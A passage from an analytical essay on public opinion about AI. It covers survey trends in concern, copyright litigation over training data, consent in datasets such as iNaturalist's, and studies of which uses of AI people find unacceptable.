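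Still, some evidence suggests that fear for jobs is increasing general concern. McClain and Park report both measures by age, and the changes between 2024 and 2026 are as follows.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs | More concerned than excited about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% to 73% (up 12) | 39% to 55% (up 16) |
| 30–49 | 66% to 74% (up 8) | 47% to 51% (up 4) |
| 65 and over | 58% to 63% (up 5) | 59% to 59% (no change) |
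| 50–64 | 69% to 72% (up 3) | 56% to 47% (down 9) |

The more a group's expectation of job losses grew, the more its overall concern grew. Four groups would line up in this order by chance one time in 24. With so few groups and a margin of error of several points on each figure, this is only suggestive, and something else could have driven both changes among the young. But it does fit the idea that people starting their careers have more reason to connect AI with work than people about to retire.

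People also tend to expect job losses to affect others rather than themselves. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest*, which includes an April 2026 survey of 2,000 members of the public, found widespread fear about jobs in general and somewhat less about respondents' own. Most people, then, expect job losses in society, but they may feel less strongly about them than about their children's schooling. National polls include too few illustrators or translators to show much about their views, which may be very different.

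### Did ChatGPT cause the rise in concern?

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. It rose to 52 per cent in 2023 and has barely changed since, with 52 per cent again in June 2026. Kennedy and colleagues date another question in the 2022 series to December of that year. If Pew asked about concern at the same time, the increase came between the first weeks after ChatGPT's release and the 2023 survey.

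This makes ChatGPT a plausible cause of the rise in concern. The rise did not simply continue a steady trend, since concern had hardly changed the year before. But ChatGPT did not create the worry about jobs, because McClain and Park note that job loss was already one of the top reasons for concern in 2021.

The timing alone doesn't show whether concern rose because of ChatGPT itself or because of other changes that came with it. People who had never used a chatbot could have become worried by reading the news. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a study that surveyed people in Switzerland before and after ChatGPT's release, shows that the share of Swiss news articles about AI rose drastically when ChatGPT was released, and that parliamentary activity on AI grew at the same time. The British government's third survey found that many people recognised existential risks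 from AI, and its researchers thought this probably reflected months of publicity.

In Pew's 2025 survey, frequent users of AI were less worried than infrequent users, the opposite of what we would expect if using chatbots made people worried. Of those who said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, 42 per cent were more concerned than excited, compared with 62 per cent of those who interacted with it less than about once a week. This doesn't prove that use is reassuring, because people who dislike AI may avoid it. Total exposure doesn't explain concern well either. The share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 33 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2025, while the share who were more concerned than excited fell slightly, from 52 to 50 per cent.

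In the Swiss study, the proportion of people who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 per cent, a figure that TechRadar's *It's not just you* also quotes. Surveying people before and after ChatGPT's release is better than relying on memory, but no country can supply a comparison group that ChatGPT never reached.

British surveys have tracked concern about specific uses of AI. The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reports the first wave, from November 2022. By late 2024, concern about AI in welfare assessment had risen from 44 to 59 per cent. Concern about driverless cars, already the highest, went from 72 to 75 per cent. The Ada Lovelace Institute counts this as a rise, but *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, by NatCen, which carried out the fieldwork, describes driverless cars as the one exception to a general increase.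 The researchers treat the changes as indicative because the first survey left out Northern Ireland and drew its sample differently.

ChatGPT doesn't make welfare assessment systems more dangerous, but it may have made people warier of anything called AI. Alternatively, people may have grown more suspicious of how governments use data. In the same period, the share of people who worried about the security of their personal information in welfare assessment rose from 19 to 33 per cent, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

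Concern may also have grown stronger even though headline figures have changed little. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks people whether AI will benefit them. Between November 2023 and June 2026, the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 27 per cent, while the share who agreed barely changed, from 38 to 36 per cent. Most of the rise in disagreement was matched by a fall in the share who were undecided.

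### How an undefined "AI" distorts the answers

Answers to a survey question about "AI" in general depend on both how people feel about various systems and which of those systems the word brings to mind. If the word starts to bring different systems to mind, the results can change even if nobody's opinion of any system has changed.

Suppose that 60 per cent of people are concerned about chatbots and 30 per cent about other kinds of AI, and that these opinions never change. Let *s* be the share of respondents who think of chatbots when they hear "AI". The proportion who say they are concerned is then

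60*s* + 30(1 − *s*).

In an invented example, 60 per cent of people are concerned about chatbots and 30 per cent about other AI systems. If a fifth of respondents think of chatbots when asked about AI, 36 per cent will say they are concerned (12 + 24). If ChatGPT then becomes famous and 70 per cent think of chatbots, the figure rises to 51 per cent (42 + 9). This 15-point rise is about as large as the one in Pew's surveys, although no respondent's feelings about either kind of system have changed.

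Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, warn that surveys from before LLMs became widely available measured views on other uses of AI, such as face recognition and targeted advertising. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of such polls, observes that the public is now knowingly using AI tools on a large scale for the first time. Before that, most people encountered AI in recommendations and spam filters without thinking of it as AI.

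This can't explain everything, since British concern also rose for uses that the researchers named. But it does mean that a trend in attitudes to "AI" is weak evidence about attitudes to any particular system. Knowing that 52 per cent of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI would do little to help a government predict whether patients would accept software that reads medical scans. Naming the use works better than defining AI, because a definition wide enough to cover the field, like the one the Ada Lovelace Institute used, still leaves respondents to choose their own example.

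### Enthusiastic about chatbots, and willing to abolish them

Many British adults are both enthusiastic and worried about AI. In June 2026 the polling company YouGov found that 42 per cent of British adults would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could, according to TechRadar. Another 22 per cent were undecided, which leaves 36 per cent who would keep it. Yet when Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025, 77 per cent agreed with the statement "I feel enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots", and 70 per cent agreed that they felt worried about the potential risks. Because these figures add up to 147 per cent, at least 47 per cent of the sample must have agreed with both.

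Some of the difference comes from who answered. Enock and Margetts recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up for online research studies. They matched the sample to the population by age, gender and region, but 92.7 per cent of participants had used an LLM, compared with 58 per cent of people in the UK in a 2026 Ipsos survey they cite. People who have never tried a chatbot, and who might be happy to see chatbots disappear, are therefore underrepresented in their results.

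The wording matters too. People tend to agree with statements put to them, which would raise both of Enock and Margetts's figures. A year earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked a random sample to rate LLMs on scales instead, and got much lower figures of 63 per cent for benefit and 47 per cent for concern. YouGov's question requires a choice that the other surveys don't. Someone can be enthusiastic about possible benefits, think the risks outweigh them, and choose abolition. "Generative AI" also includes fake videos and machine-made pictures, which someone who likes using a chatbot for recipes may detest. TechRadar reports that YouGov's respondents were largely positive about ChatGPT itself.

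Among people aged 18 to 24, 55 per cent would get rid of generative AI and 27 per cent would not, although other studies suggest that this age group is among its most active users. Some may use it because their classmates and rivals for jobs do, and they may prefer getting rid of it for everyone to giving it up alone.

YouGov's figure is the clearest sign of hostility to generative AI in particular. But to show that people single it out, a pollster would have to ask the same question about driverless cars or the use of AI in welfare assessment. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, more people were concerned about both of these than about LLMs, and fewer thought them beneficial, so many might choose to get rid of them too.

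## The objection to training on people's work without consent

Copyright was only a middling worry about LLMs in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, but authors, artists and songwriters, or the companies that hold their rights, have taken the matter to court in several countries. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers trained generative models on people's work.
2. They did not ask those people or pay them.
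3. What the models produce draws on the value of that work and competes with it.
4. The developers therefore wronged them.

The third step of this argument is about livelihoods rather than permission. If people mainly object to the competition, asking for their consent and paying them may not resolve the objection.

### The argument step by step

Hardly anyone denies that developers used other people's work. The developers' defenders say that a model learns from a book much as a reader does, and that nobody needs permission to learn. By this reasoning, a thriller writer who has read a thousand thrillers owes their authors only the price of the books. In June 2025 two federal judges in California disagreed on this comparison. William Alsup, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, likened training to teaching schoolchildren to write. Two days later Vince Chhabria rejected the analogy in *Kadrey v. Meta*,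 as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. He objected that one person with a language model can produce any number of books, while someone who has learned to write from books still has to write each new one.

The comparison also fails where a model can reproduce text it was trained on. Training raises the probability the model gives to each next token in a text, and if the text appears many times in the training data, that probability can approach 1. If a model gives each correct token of a 100-token song lyric a probability of 0.5, it will produce the whole lyric about once in 10³⁰ attempts. At 0.99, it will do so 37 per cent of the time.

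GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that a model which has memorised lyrics contains a reproduction of them (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). A week earlier the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty v. Stability AI*, a photo agency's case against the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It held that a model which doesn't store the pictures is not an "infringing copy" of them. The two cases involved different laws and different evidence. A famous lyric appears on hundreds of websites, while most photographs appear on a few. "Learning is not copying" is a fair description of what happens to most works in the training data, but not all. It also leaves out the copies that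 developers make when they assemble the data.

Another defence is that people who put pictures or essays on the open web are inviting strangers to look at them, and search engines have copied web pages for decades with few complaints. The Munich court rejected a version of this defence. According to CMS, another law firm, it found no implied consent because having a model memorise and reproduce a work is not a normal or expected use of it. Likewise, a painter who hangs a picture in a café window hasn't agreed to let passers-by sell prints of it. But reviewers and parodists use people's work without asking, often in ways the authors hate, and few people think they should need permission. So using someone's work without asking is wrong only if that kind of use requires permission.

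Each work also contributes almost nothing to the training data. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, or four billionths of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its larger model. If a developer divided $1 billion among authors by number of tokens, the novelist would get about $4.

The usual reply is that each contribution is tiny but all of them together are indispensable. Radio stations pay for the songs they play, although any one song is a minute part of a year's broadcasting. Contributions are also less even than a count of tokens suggests. A request for a picture in a named illustrator's style draws far more on that illustrator's work than on the work of the millions of others in the data. *Generative AI Is a Crisis for Copyright Law* (Crawford and Schultz, 2024) describes generative AI's ability to replicate a style as one reason artists and designers feel their existence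 is at stake.

The reply is a good argument for paying authors as a group, but a weaker one for giving each author a veto. A novelist who withdraws one book hardly affects the model, and still has to compete with a model trained on everyone else's work.

Competition alone doesn't wrong anyone either, since novelists compete with one another all the time. The fourth step follows from the first three only with a further principle, something like "you may not use my work without permission to build a substitute for it". Many people would accept that principle, but it means that whether training wrongs someone depends on what the model is for, as well as on how the developer got the data.

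### How developers gather training data

The developers of image generators took most of their training pictures from the web. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a collection that Crawford and Schultz describe as five billion images and captions harvested from the internet. Nobody can check that many by hand. Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, describes two ways of cleaning such collections. Developers may use smaller models to judge, for example, whether a picture is pornographic or whether its caption fits, but the smaller models' mistakes then carry over into the larger one. Or they may pay workers overseas well under the US minimum wage to look through often disturbing material.

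iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of plants, animals and fungi, built its recogniser from its own members' photographs. By the time Knowing Machines wrote about it, three million people had contributed 160 million observations. Members also supply the labels. Anyone can suggest what a photograph shows, and an observation counts as "research grade" if at least two-thirds of those suggesting a name agree. Suppose four people have named a spider and three of them say it is a wolf spider. That is 75 per cent, which is enough. If two more people then disagree, support falls to 50 per cent, which is not. A species joins the model once it has more than 100 research-grade observations.

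The experts who label recordings for Merlin Sound ID are volunteers too, many of them experienced recordists. They work directly with the machine learning researchers and help them find the model's mistakes. iNaturalist's members also look for mistakes after each release of its model, such as a tendency to identify blobs of insulating foam as fungi, and collect observations to help correct them.

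These volunteers have much more say than an illustrator whose portfolio ended up in LAION-5B, but their consent is fairly general. When Google's researchers trained Perch on recordings from iNaturalist and Xeno-Canto, they relied on the terms under which people had shared them and did not ask each recordist. People who agree to one use may also object to another, and in 2025 iNaturalist members protested about its plans for generative AI. The volunteers do get a free tool that does something they care about, and it doesn't take away their income, because hardly any of them were selling identifications.

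Medical models learn from patients' scans and records. To train a program that reads mammograms, developers need thousands of images and doctors' conclusions about each. Hospitals often remove the names and share the records without asking every patient, and the law in many countries allows this. A patient who had a mammogram ten years ago may not know that it was used to train a model, much as a blogger may not know that their posts were used to train a language model.

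The best-known British dispute began in 2015, when the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, gave the AI company DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that warns doctors about acute kidney injury. The hospitals argued that patients had implicitly consented because the app was for their direct care. In 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, found that the Royal Free had broken the law, because patients would not reasonably have expected the hospitals to use their records to test an app and the hospitals had not told them enough about it. A claim for damages on behalf of all the patients failed in the Court of Appeal in 2024, largely because their circumstances differed too much for a single claim.

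Like the argument that "publication invites reading", the hospitals' defence treats permission for one purpose as permission for another. But Streams applied a fixed formula to blood tests and did not use machine learning. The patients' grievance was about privacy. They weren't asking for a share of the profits, and an app that detects kidney injury doesn't compete with patients.

Radiologists have a complaint closer to the illustrator's. Their readings often serve as labels in a model's training data, and the finished model does part of their job. Few of them probably gave individual permission. Yet the use of their readings has attracted much less attention than the use of drawings, perhaps because radiologists write reports as salaried hospital employees and never expect to own them.

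### What the courts have decided

American cases depend on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A use is "transformative" if it serves a new purpose, and this counts strongly in its favour.

In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup considered how Anthropic used books separately from how it got them. In a summary quoted by Sookman (2025), he called training "exceedingly transformative" and fair. He also found it fair to scan books Anthropic had bought, but not to keep a library of pirated ones. His *Order on Fair Use* records that the company downloaded at least five million copies of books from one pirate site in 2021 and two million from another in 2022.

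Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per work, four times the statutory minimum of $750. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes the money as compensation for using pirated books to train Claude. That is slightly misleading, because Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, and according to the Authors Guild, Anthropic has said that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it released commercially. Authors gave up only claims about past acquisition and copying, and can still sue over what Claude produces. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. The settlement is therefore closer to a penalty for piracy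 than to a licence fee, and a company that bought every book second-hand and scanned it could have avoided paying it.

Meta also won *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, on narrower grounds. Chhabria (2025) found Meta's use "highly transformative" but thought that harm to the market could outweigh this. By training on copyrighted work, a company may build a machine that floods the market with rival books, songs and pictures, and so weakens the incentive to create new ones. Lawyers call this harm market dilution, and it need not involve copying any particular book. Meta argued that this kind of harm was not relevant, but the judge disagreed, writing "that can't be right" in a passage that the Authors Guild quotes.

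The authors lost because they had barely raised the point. According to Mass Law Blog, they offered no expert analysis of lost sales, while Meta produced data showing that the launch of its model had not affected their sales. Future plaintiffs would have to show that the model in question can produce full-length works in the same genre, that these reach the market in large numbers, and that readers choose them over the originals. Publishers Weekly reports that Chhabria insisted the ruling meant only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments", not that Meta's conduct was lawful.

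Market dilution is the legal idea that comes closest to the everyday distinction between generative AI and other machine learning. A bird recogniser can't flood the market for bird recordings, because it doesn't make any. But the theory would protect some authors better than others. A reader who wants any cosy mystery might take a machine-made one, while a reader waiting for a favourite novelist's next book probably won't.

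The question of whether authors have also lost licence fees is circular, because a market for licences may exist only if the law requires developers to buy them. Alsup accepted that such a market might develop, but held that it was "not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit", as the law firm Kilpatrick notes. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, disagrees, and in October it told a New York court hearing a large group of cases against OpenAI that robust licensing markets already exist. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, argues that training is fair use and calls the same litigation the most important opportunity yet to resolve the issue. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that American courts had not settled it by 5 November 2026.

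European courts have no general fair use rule, but German law allows copying for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections. In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the Munich court held that this exception covers assembling the training data but not training a model that absorbs the lyrics themselves. It also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics that ChatGPT produced, rejecting the company's argument that users were. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case summary, lists OpenAI's appeal as pending. In July 2026 GEMA won most of a second case in Munich, against the music generator Suno, though that ruling isn't final either. *KI-Urteil* (2026), on the German music site laut.de, reports that Suno may not copy certain works or train on them without permission. The case centred on six songs, among them "Forever Young", which Suno admitted using during development.

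Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that, in the view of an adviser to the European Union's top court, Google may be liable for answers from its chatbot Gemini that infringe copyright. Because this liability would concern the chatbot's answers, a developer might comply by blocking some of them without changing how it trains.

Britain's main case, brought by Getty, barely addresses training because Getty dropped that part of its claim during the trial. Tobitt (2025) reports that it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The High Court ruled on the remaining question, finding that the finished model does not count as an infringing copy. Getty took that point to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* cautions that the appeal will leave some questions open.

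### The search engine that lost

On 29 September 2026, an American appeal court ruled for the first time on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The case concerned a search engine that did not generate any text of its own.

Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, adds headnotes to court opinions. Each headnote is a short note that states one point of law and links to the passage it comes from. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up founded by three computer science students, wanted to build a rival service that would answer lawyers' plain-language questions with relevant passages from about ten million uncopyrighted opinions. The court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how ROSS trained its system.

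ROSS hired a company to write about 25,000 memos. Each had a legal question and four to six passages, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant according to how well they answered it. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the passage labelled "great" was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote behind the question. The program learned from these examples which passages suit which questions. This is supervised learning, the same general method used to train Perch, which learned from recordings labelled by species.

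The trial court had compared headnotes, memos and opinions, and found that ROSS had copied 2,243 headnotes. None of this text reached ROSS's customers. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says this counted in ROSS's favour in the 2025 ruling, but ROSS still lost. It had advertised against Westlaw, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms did switch. The appeal court called this an ordinary copyright case, and said ROSS wanted to be a direct competitor and used the headnotes for a "highly similar purpose".

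The law has gone almost the opposite way from public opinion on this point. In *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the generative models' versatility helped the defence, because producing new text serves a different purpose from any book in the training data. ROSS had no such defence because its program did only one job, which Westlaw already did. A start-up that trained a bird recogniser on another company's copyrighted labels to take that company's customers might well lose for the same reason.

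Rightsholders think the decision reaches further, as Madigan (2026) argues for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out before the hearing that ROSS competed more directly with its source than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do, and that headnotes are not very creative. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in California or New York. Authors Alliance (2026) argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* that the judges misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. That worry is reasonable here because Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's language.

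The case had little to do with the consent of the editors who wrote the headnotes. Thomson Reuters owns the headnotes and has used them to train its own AI search function. If that function ever reduces the need for editors, copyright will not protect the editors whose work trained it.

### Whether consent explains the difference

People can evidently put up with weak consent when they value what an AI system produces and it isn't a substitute for what the contributors sell. Few people seem to object to NatureLM-audio, although it relies on a version of Llama, the language model at issue in *Kadrey*. They may not know about the connection, but someone who heard about it would probably still see a difference between identifying a wren and writing a novel. Cancer scanning was popular in the British survey, although many such programs learn from the records of patients who weren't asked individually.

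Training an image generator only on licensed pictures would end lawsuits like Getty's, but artists would still have to compete with the generator, just as narrators compete with a fairly paid colleague's synthetic voice. Chhabria's market dilution theory wouldn't help them, because it applies only in judging whether unlicensed copying was fair, so a developer with a licence for every picture could legally flood the market.

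A licence doesn't always mean that the person who made the work has consented. Publishers, stock agencies and record companies often hold the rights, and they can sell a licence that the creator would have refused. Crawford and Schultz point out that many film writers, actors and directors own no copyright in their work, and see their union agreements as an early model for protecting them.

Adobe's image generator Firefly, released in 2023, comes fairly close to this imagined case. Adobe trained it mainly on its own library of stock pictures, along with openly licensed and out-of-copyright work, and paid the library's contributors a bonus. Some were still angry. They had accepted Adobe's terms before image generators were a commercial product, and they expected Firefly's pictures to compete with the ones they sold through the same library. Their complaints don't tell us how most contributors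 felt, but they show that people can still have both grievances after agreeing to a valid contract and being paid.

Other creators do accept payment. Authors or publishers claimed about 91 per cent of the more than 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement, according to the Associated Press. But accepting $3,000 for something a company has already done is different from agreeing to let the company keep doing it, and the sum is small compared with the income from a career.

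There is less evidence about audiences. Some TikTok users disliked AI-generated art because they thought it copied artists unfairly, and others because it unsettled them. Researchers could measure how common each reason is with a simple experiment. They would show everyone the same picture, tell one group that its generator learned from unlicensed art and another that every artist had agreed and been paid, and then ask both groups what they thought of it. A third group, told that a person had painted it, would show how much people disliked the picture itself, and so how much of the remaining dislike consent could explain.

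## Objections that would remain if no job were lost

On 10 June 2025, iNaturalist announced that Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, had given it $1.5 million to develop generative AI tools. For years, members had used a species classifier trained on their own photographs, mostly without complaint. But they protested against the new plan in comments on the announcement, on the site's forum and on Bluesky, and some said they would delete their accounts. Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant* reports that the site has more than 3.7 million users, about 430,000 of whom help to identify what others have seen. Hardly any users earn money from the site, so the dispute is a good test of whether people object to generative AI only when they fear for their income.

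### The iNaturalist dispute

iNaturalist's classifier suggests a name for the plant or animal in a photograph but gives no reasons. The organisation wanted a tool that would explain each suggestion and describe how to tell similar species apart, apparently by summarising advice from members' comments. It aimed to have a working demonstration by the end of 2025.

Many critics objected to the energy and water that generative AI uses, and to the habitat damage from mining rare-earth metals for its hardware. Others expected the tool to produce false information about species. Some worried that people would treat its answers as authoritative, which would devalue the work of professional taxonomists, the scientists who classify species. A summary posted in the main forum thread, *What is this*, also lists distrust of Google and a fear of losing the expertise and conversation that members value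 in the site. Only the complaint about taxonomists has much to do with anyone's livelihood, and most of the people who made it were presumably not taxonomists.

iNaturalist apologised for explaining the plan badly. It said it would not replace members' identifications or give Google special access to their data, and that it would drop the demonstration if it proved unhelpful, made the data worse or had an outsized environmental impact. Its executive director, Scott Loarie, promised to keep "AI generated slop" off the site. In *What is this*, the organisation described the money as a standard grant that required only a demonstration and gave Google nothing in return except some good publicity.

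This satisfied some of the critics. One member, who had led the opposition and compiled figures showing overwhelming disapproval, was reassured after a three-hour meeting with the staff. Others complained that they still couldn't tell whether iNaturalist intended to use generative AI. Some members left, and one who remained was worried about scientists whose research relied on the deleted observations. That member had also feared a new backlog of unidentified sightings but found none.

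A year earlier, much the same idea had been well received. In *Search iNaturalist photos with text*, Loarie (2024) said he hoped to build "Vision Language Models" that would explain the classifier's suggestions. They might point out that a striped rocket frog's white stripe ends above the leg, while a rainforest rocket frog's reaches the groin. A model that writes such explanations is generative, whatever it is called, yet the first comments were friendly, and one was simply "Exciting!" The comparison is inexact because members in 2024 had a new photo search to try, the explanations were a distant goal, and a few early comments can't be weighed against a thread with hundreds of posts. Still, the words "generative AI" and "Google" probably contributed to the later objections.

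Members also disagreed about how much the technique mattered. One argued that a model built only for wildlife would be smaller than ChatGPT, so it would use less energy and make fewer things up. Another replied that predictive and generative AI are "very, very different". The first member had a point about energy, at least, because a model's size affects its energy use more directly than its type does.

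### Performance and principle

Some objections should fade as a system improves, such as a naturalist's fear that it will make false identifications. But a naturalist who thinks people ought to learn about wildlife from one another has as much reason to object to an accurate tool, and perhaps more, because a better tool is more tempting to use.

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate objections to AI's performance from objections of principle in *Performance or Principle*, a working paper from October 2025. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. According to Downes, Cranefield and Wu's *Morally Repugnant AI?* (2026), each person read standard descriptions of ten randomly chosen occupations and said whether AI, with its current abilities, should assist with the core tasks or take them over. Participants then answered again, imagining AI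 that did the job better than people and at a much lower cost.

Majorities supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations with current AI, and 58 per cent with the imagined AI. The rise is the opposite of what would be expected from respondents who objected mainly to job losses, since an employer has far more reason to replace workers with something better and cheaper. But nobody was asked about their own job. Riley warns in SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Chinese university's repost of an article about the study, that people may be less comfortable when automation actually happens.

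Friis and Riley also measured what they call moral repugnance, the belief that using AI for a job is wrong however well it performs. People responded to seven statements, for example that machines should never do the job even if AI becomes far more capable, and the researchers averaged the responses into a score from 1 to 7. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists the extremes:

| Highest scores | | Lowest scores | |
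|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

The researchers counted an occupation as repugnant to automate only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval of its average score lay above 4, the midpoint. About 12 per cent of occupations met this test. The test was strict because each occupation had only about 25 raters. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, for example, the interval would extend about 0.6 (1.96 × 1.5 ÷ √25) on either side of the average, so an occupation would need an average of about 4.6 to qualify. With more raters, some of the occupations that the researchers classed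 as ambivalent would probably have joined the 12 per cent.

*Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, also lists artists and funeral directors among the 12 per cent. This is good evidence, from the general public rather than from artists, that many people object to machine-made art on principle. Artists' own views are harder to interpret because they have income at stake. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) cites a 2026 study in which 99 per cent of the visual artists polled disliked AI and 85 per cent refused to use it at all.

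The rest of the list doesn't match the division between generative and task-specific systems. A chatbot could imitate a therapist, but replacing a childcare worker or an athlete would take a robot. Few people seem to mind that a language model could do much of a search marketing strategist's work. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* gives fraud examiner as an example of a job that AI can do but people want to keep human, and fraud detection is a classic use of task-specific models. The protected occupations also tend to pay better and to employ more white people and more women, so the public's objections would do little to protect many low-paid workers.

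People who use generative AI at work often make distinctions between tasks that are too fine to show up in a survey about whole occupations. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about what they would and wouldn't use it for, and some of their objections would remain even if the models improved. A marketer would use it to make infographics but not pictures of products for sale, because customers need to trust those. Another participant would extend an existing promotional image with AI but thought that generating a whole show poster took away "the integrity of art itself". An academic would use it to get key points for a lecture but not to write the lecture, because the lecture would then no longer be her own contribution.

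### What makes a use of AI unacceptable

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, looked more closely at people's reasons. They asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI, with each person rating 12 of them from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Participants also ticked whether each one was risky, created benefit, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability. The list covered many generative uses, but not art or music. A selection follows, with the share of people who ticked each of three qualities.

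| Use | Type | Acceptability | Risky | Dishonest | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails and summarising meetings | Generative | 5.88 | 15% | 8% | 8% |
| Detecting financial fraud | Task-specific | 5.60 | 33% | 3% | 17% |
| Customer service with no human involved | Mostly generative | 5.12 | 22% | 9% | 25% |
| Drug discovery | Either | 4.89 | 42% | 11% | 14% |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Either | 3.75 | 68% | 11% | 38% |
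| Replacing a worker because AI is more efficient | Either | 3.68 | 35% | 21% | 40% |
| Driving a car with nobody on board | Task-specific | 3.43 | 94% | 3% | 28% |
| Making a dating profile more attractive | Generative | 3.23 | 19% | 84% | 35% |
| A romance with a voice or text system | Generative | 2.11 | 46% | 19% | 91% |
| Looking after children with a robot | Task-specific | 1.89 | 86% | 11% | 78% |

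Some uses of both generative AI and task-specific machine learning rank among the most acceptable, and others among the least. People dislike driverless cars because they seem dangerous, AI-improved dating profiles because they seem dishonest, and AI romances because they seem unnatural. People find romance with a chatbot much less acceptable than replacing a worker with AI, even though the romance takes no one's job.

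The five qualities together accounted for 91 per cent of the differences in acceptability between the 100 items, while risk and benefit alone accounted for 70 per cent. For uses by organisations, the researchers' formula is

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64R + 1.05B − 2.27D − 2.62U − 0.99A,

where R, B, D, U and A are the proportions of people who ticked risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural and less accountable. It can serve as a rough check on whether job loss counts for something extra. For replacing a worker with more efficient AI, the formula predicts 4.05 and the actual rating was 3.68, so people liked it a little less than the five qualities imply. But for customer service with no human involved, which also puts people out of work, it predicts 4.86 and the rating was 5.12. Job loss therefore doesn't seem to carry a consistent penalty of its own, although some people may have had it in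 mind when they ticked "risky" or left "creates benefit" blank.

### Whether opposition to AI is moral

A group of psychologists has argued that much of the opposition to AI is moral and that practical arguments won't change it. In an early version of their paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents of AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded the possible risks and benefits. This was not true of chatbots, the fourth application studied, perhaps because more people think of them as tools and judge them by how useful they are. In another version, most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial.

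The first of four studies in the latest version analysed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that they treated AI as a moral issue about as much as they did genetically modified food and vaccines. Moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, which fits the idea that generative AI set off the reaction. However, American headlines may not be typical of the world's. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compared the moral vocabulary of news stories by region and found that North American coverage emphasised risk, exploitation and greed more, and progress, prosperity and cooperation less.

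The second and third studies surveyed representative samples of Americans. In the fourth, some of the same people did a grading task in which they could use AI, up to 573 days after the survey. Their earlier moral views predicted their behaviour. People who had moralised AI one standard deviation more in the survey used it 42 per cent less, even when using it would have benefited them.

The researchers also found that a single underlying attitude explained people's views better than separate attitudes to each application did. In the usual model for this, person *i*'s view of application *j* is

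xᵢⱼ = λⱼmᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where *m* is the person's general moral attitude to AI, λ is how strongly that attitude affects views of the application, and *e* is everything else. With standardised scores, the correlation between views of any two applications should equal the product of their λs. If λ were 0.8 for art and 0.7 for legal AI, for example, the correlation would be 0.56. People who condemn AI art would then usually condemn legal AI as well, though not always.

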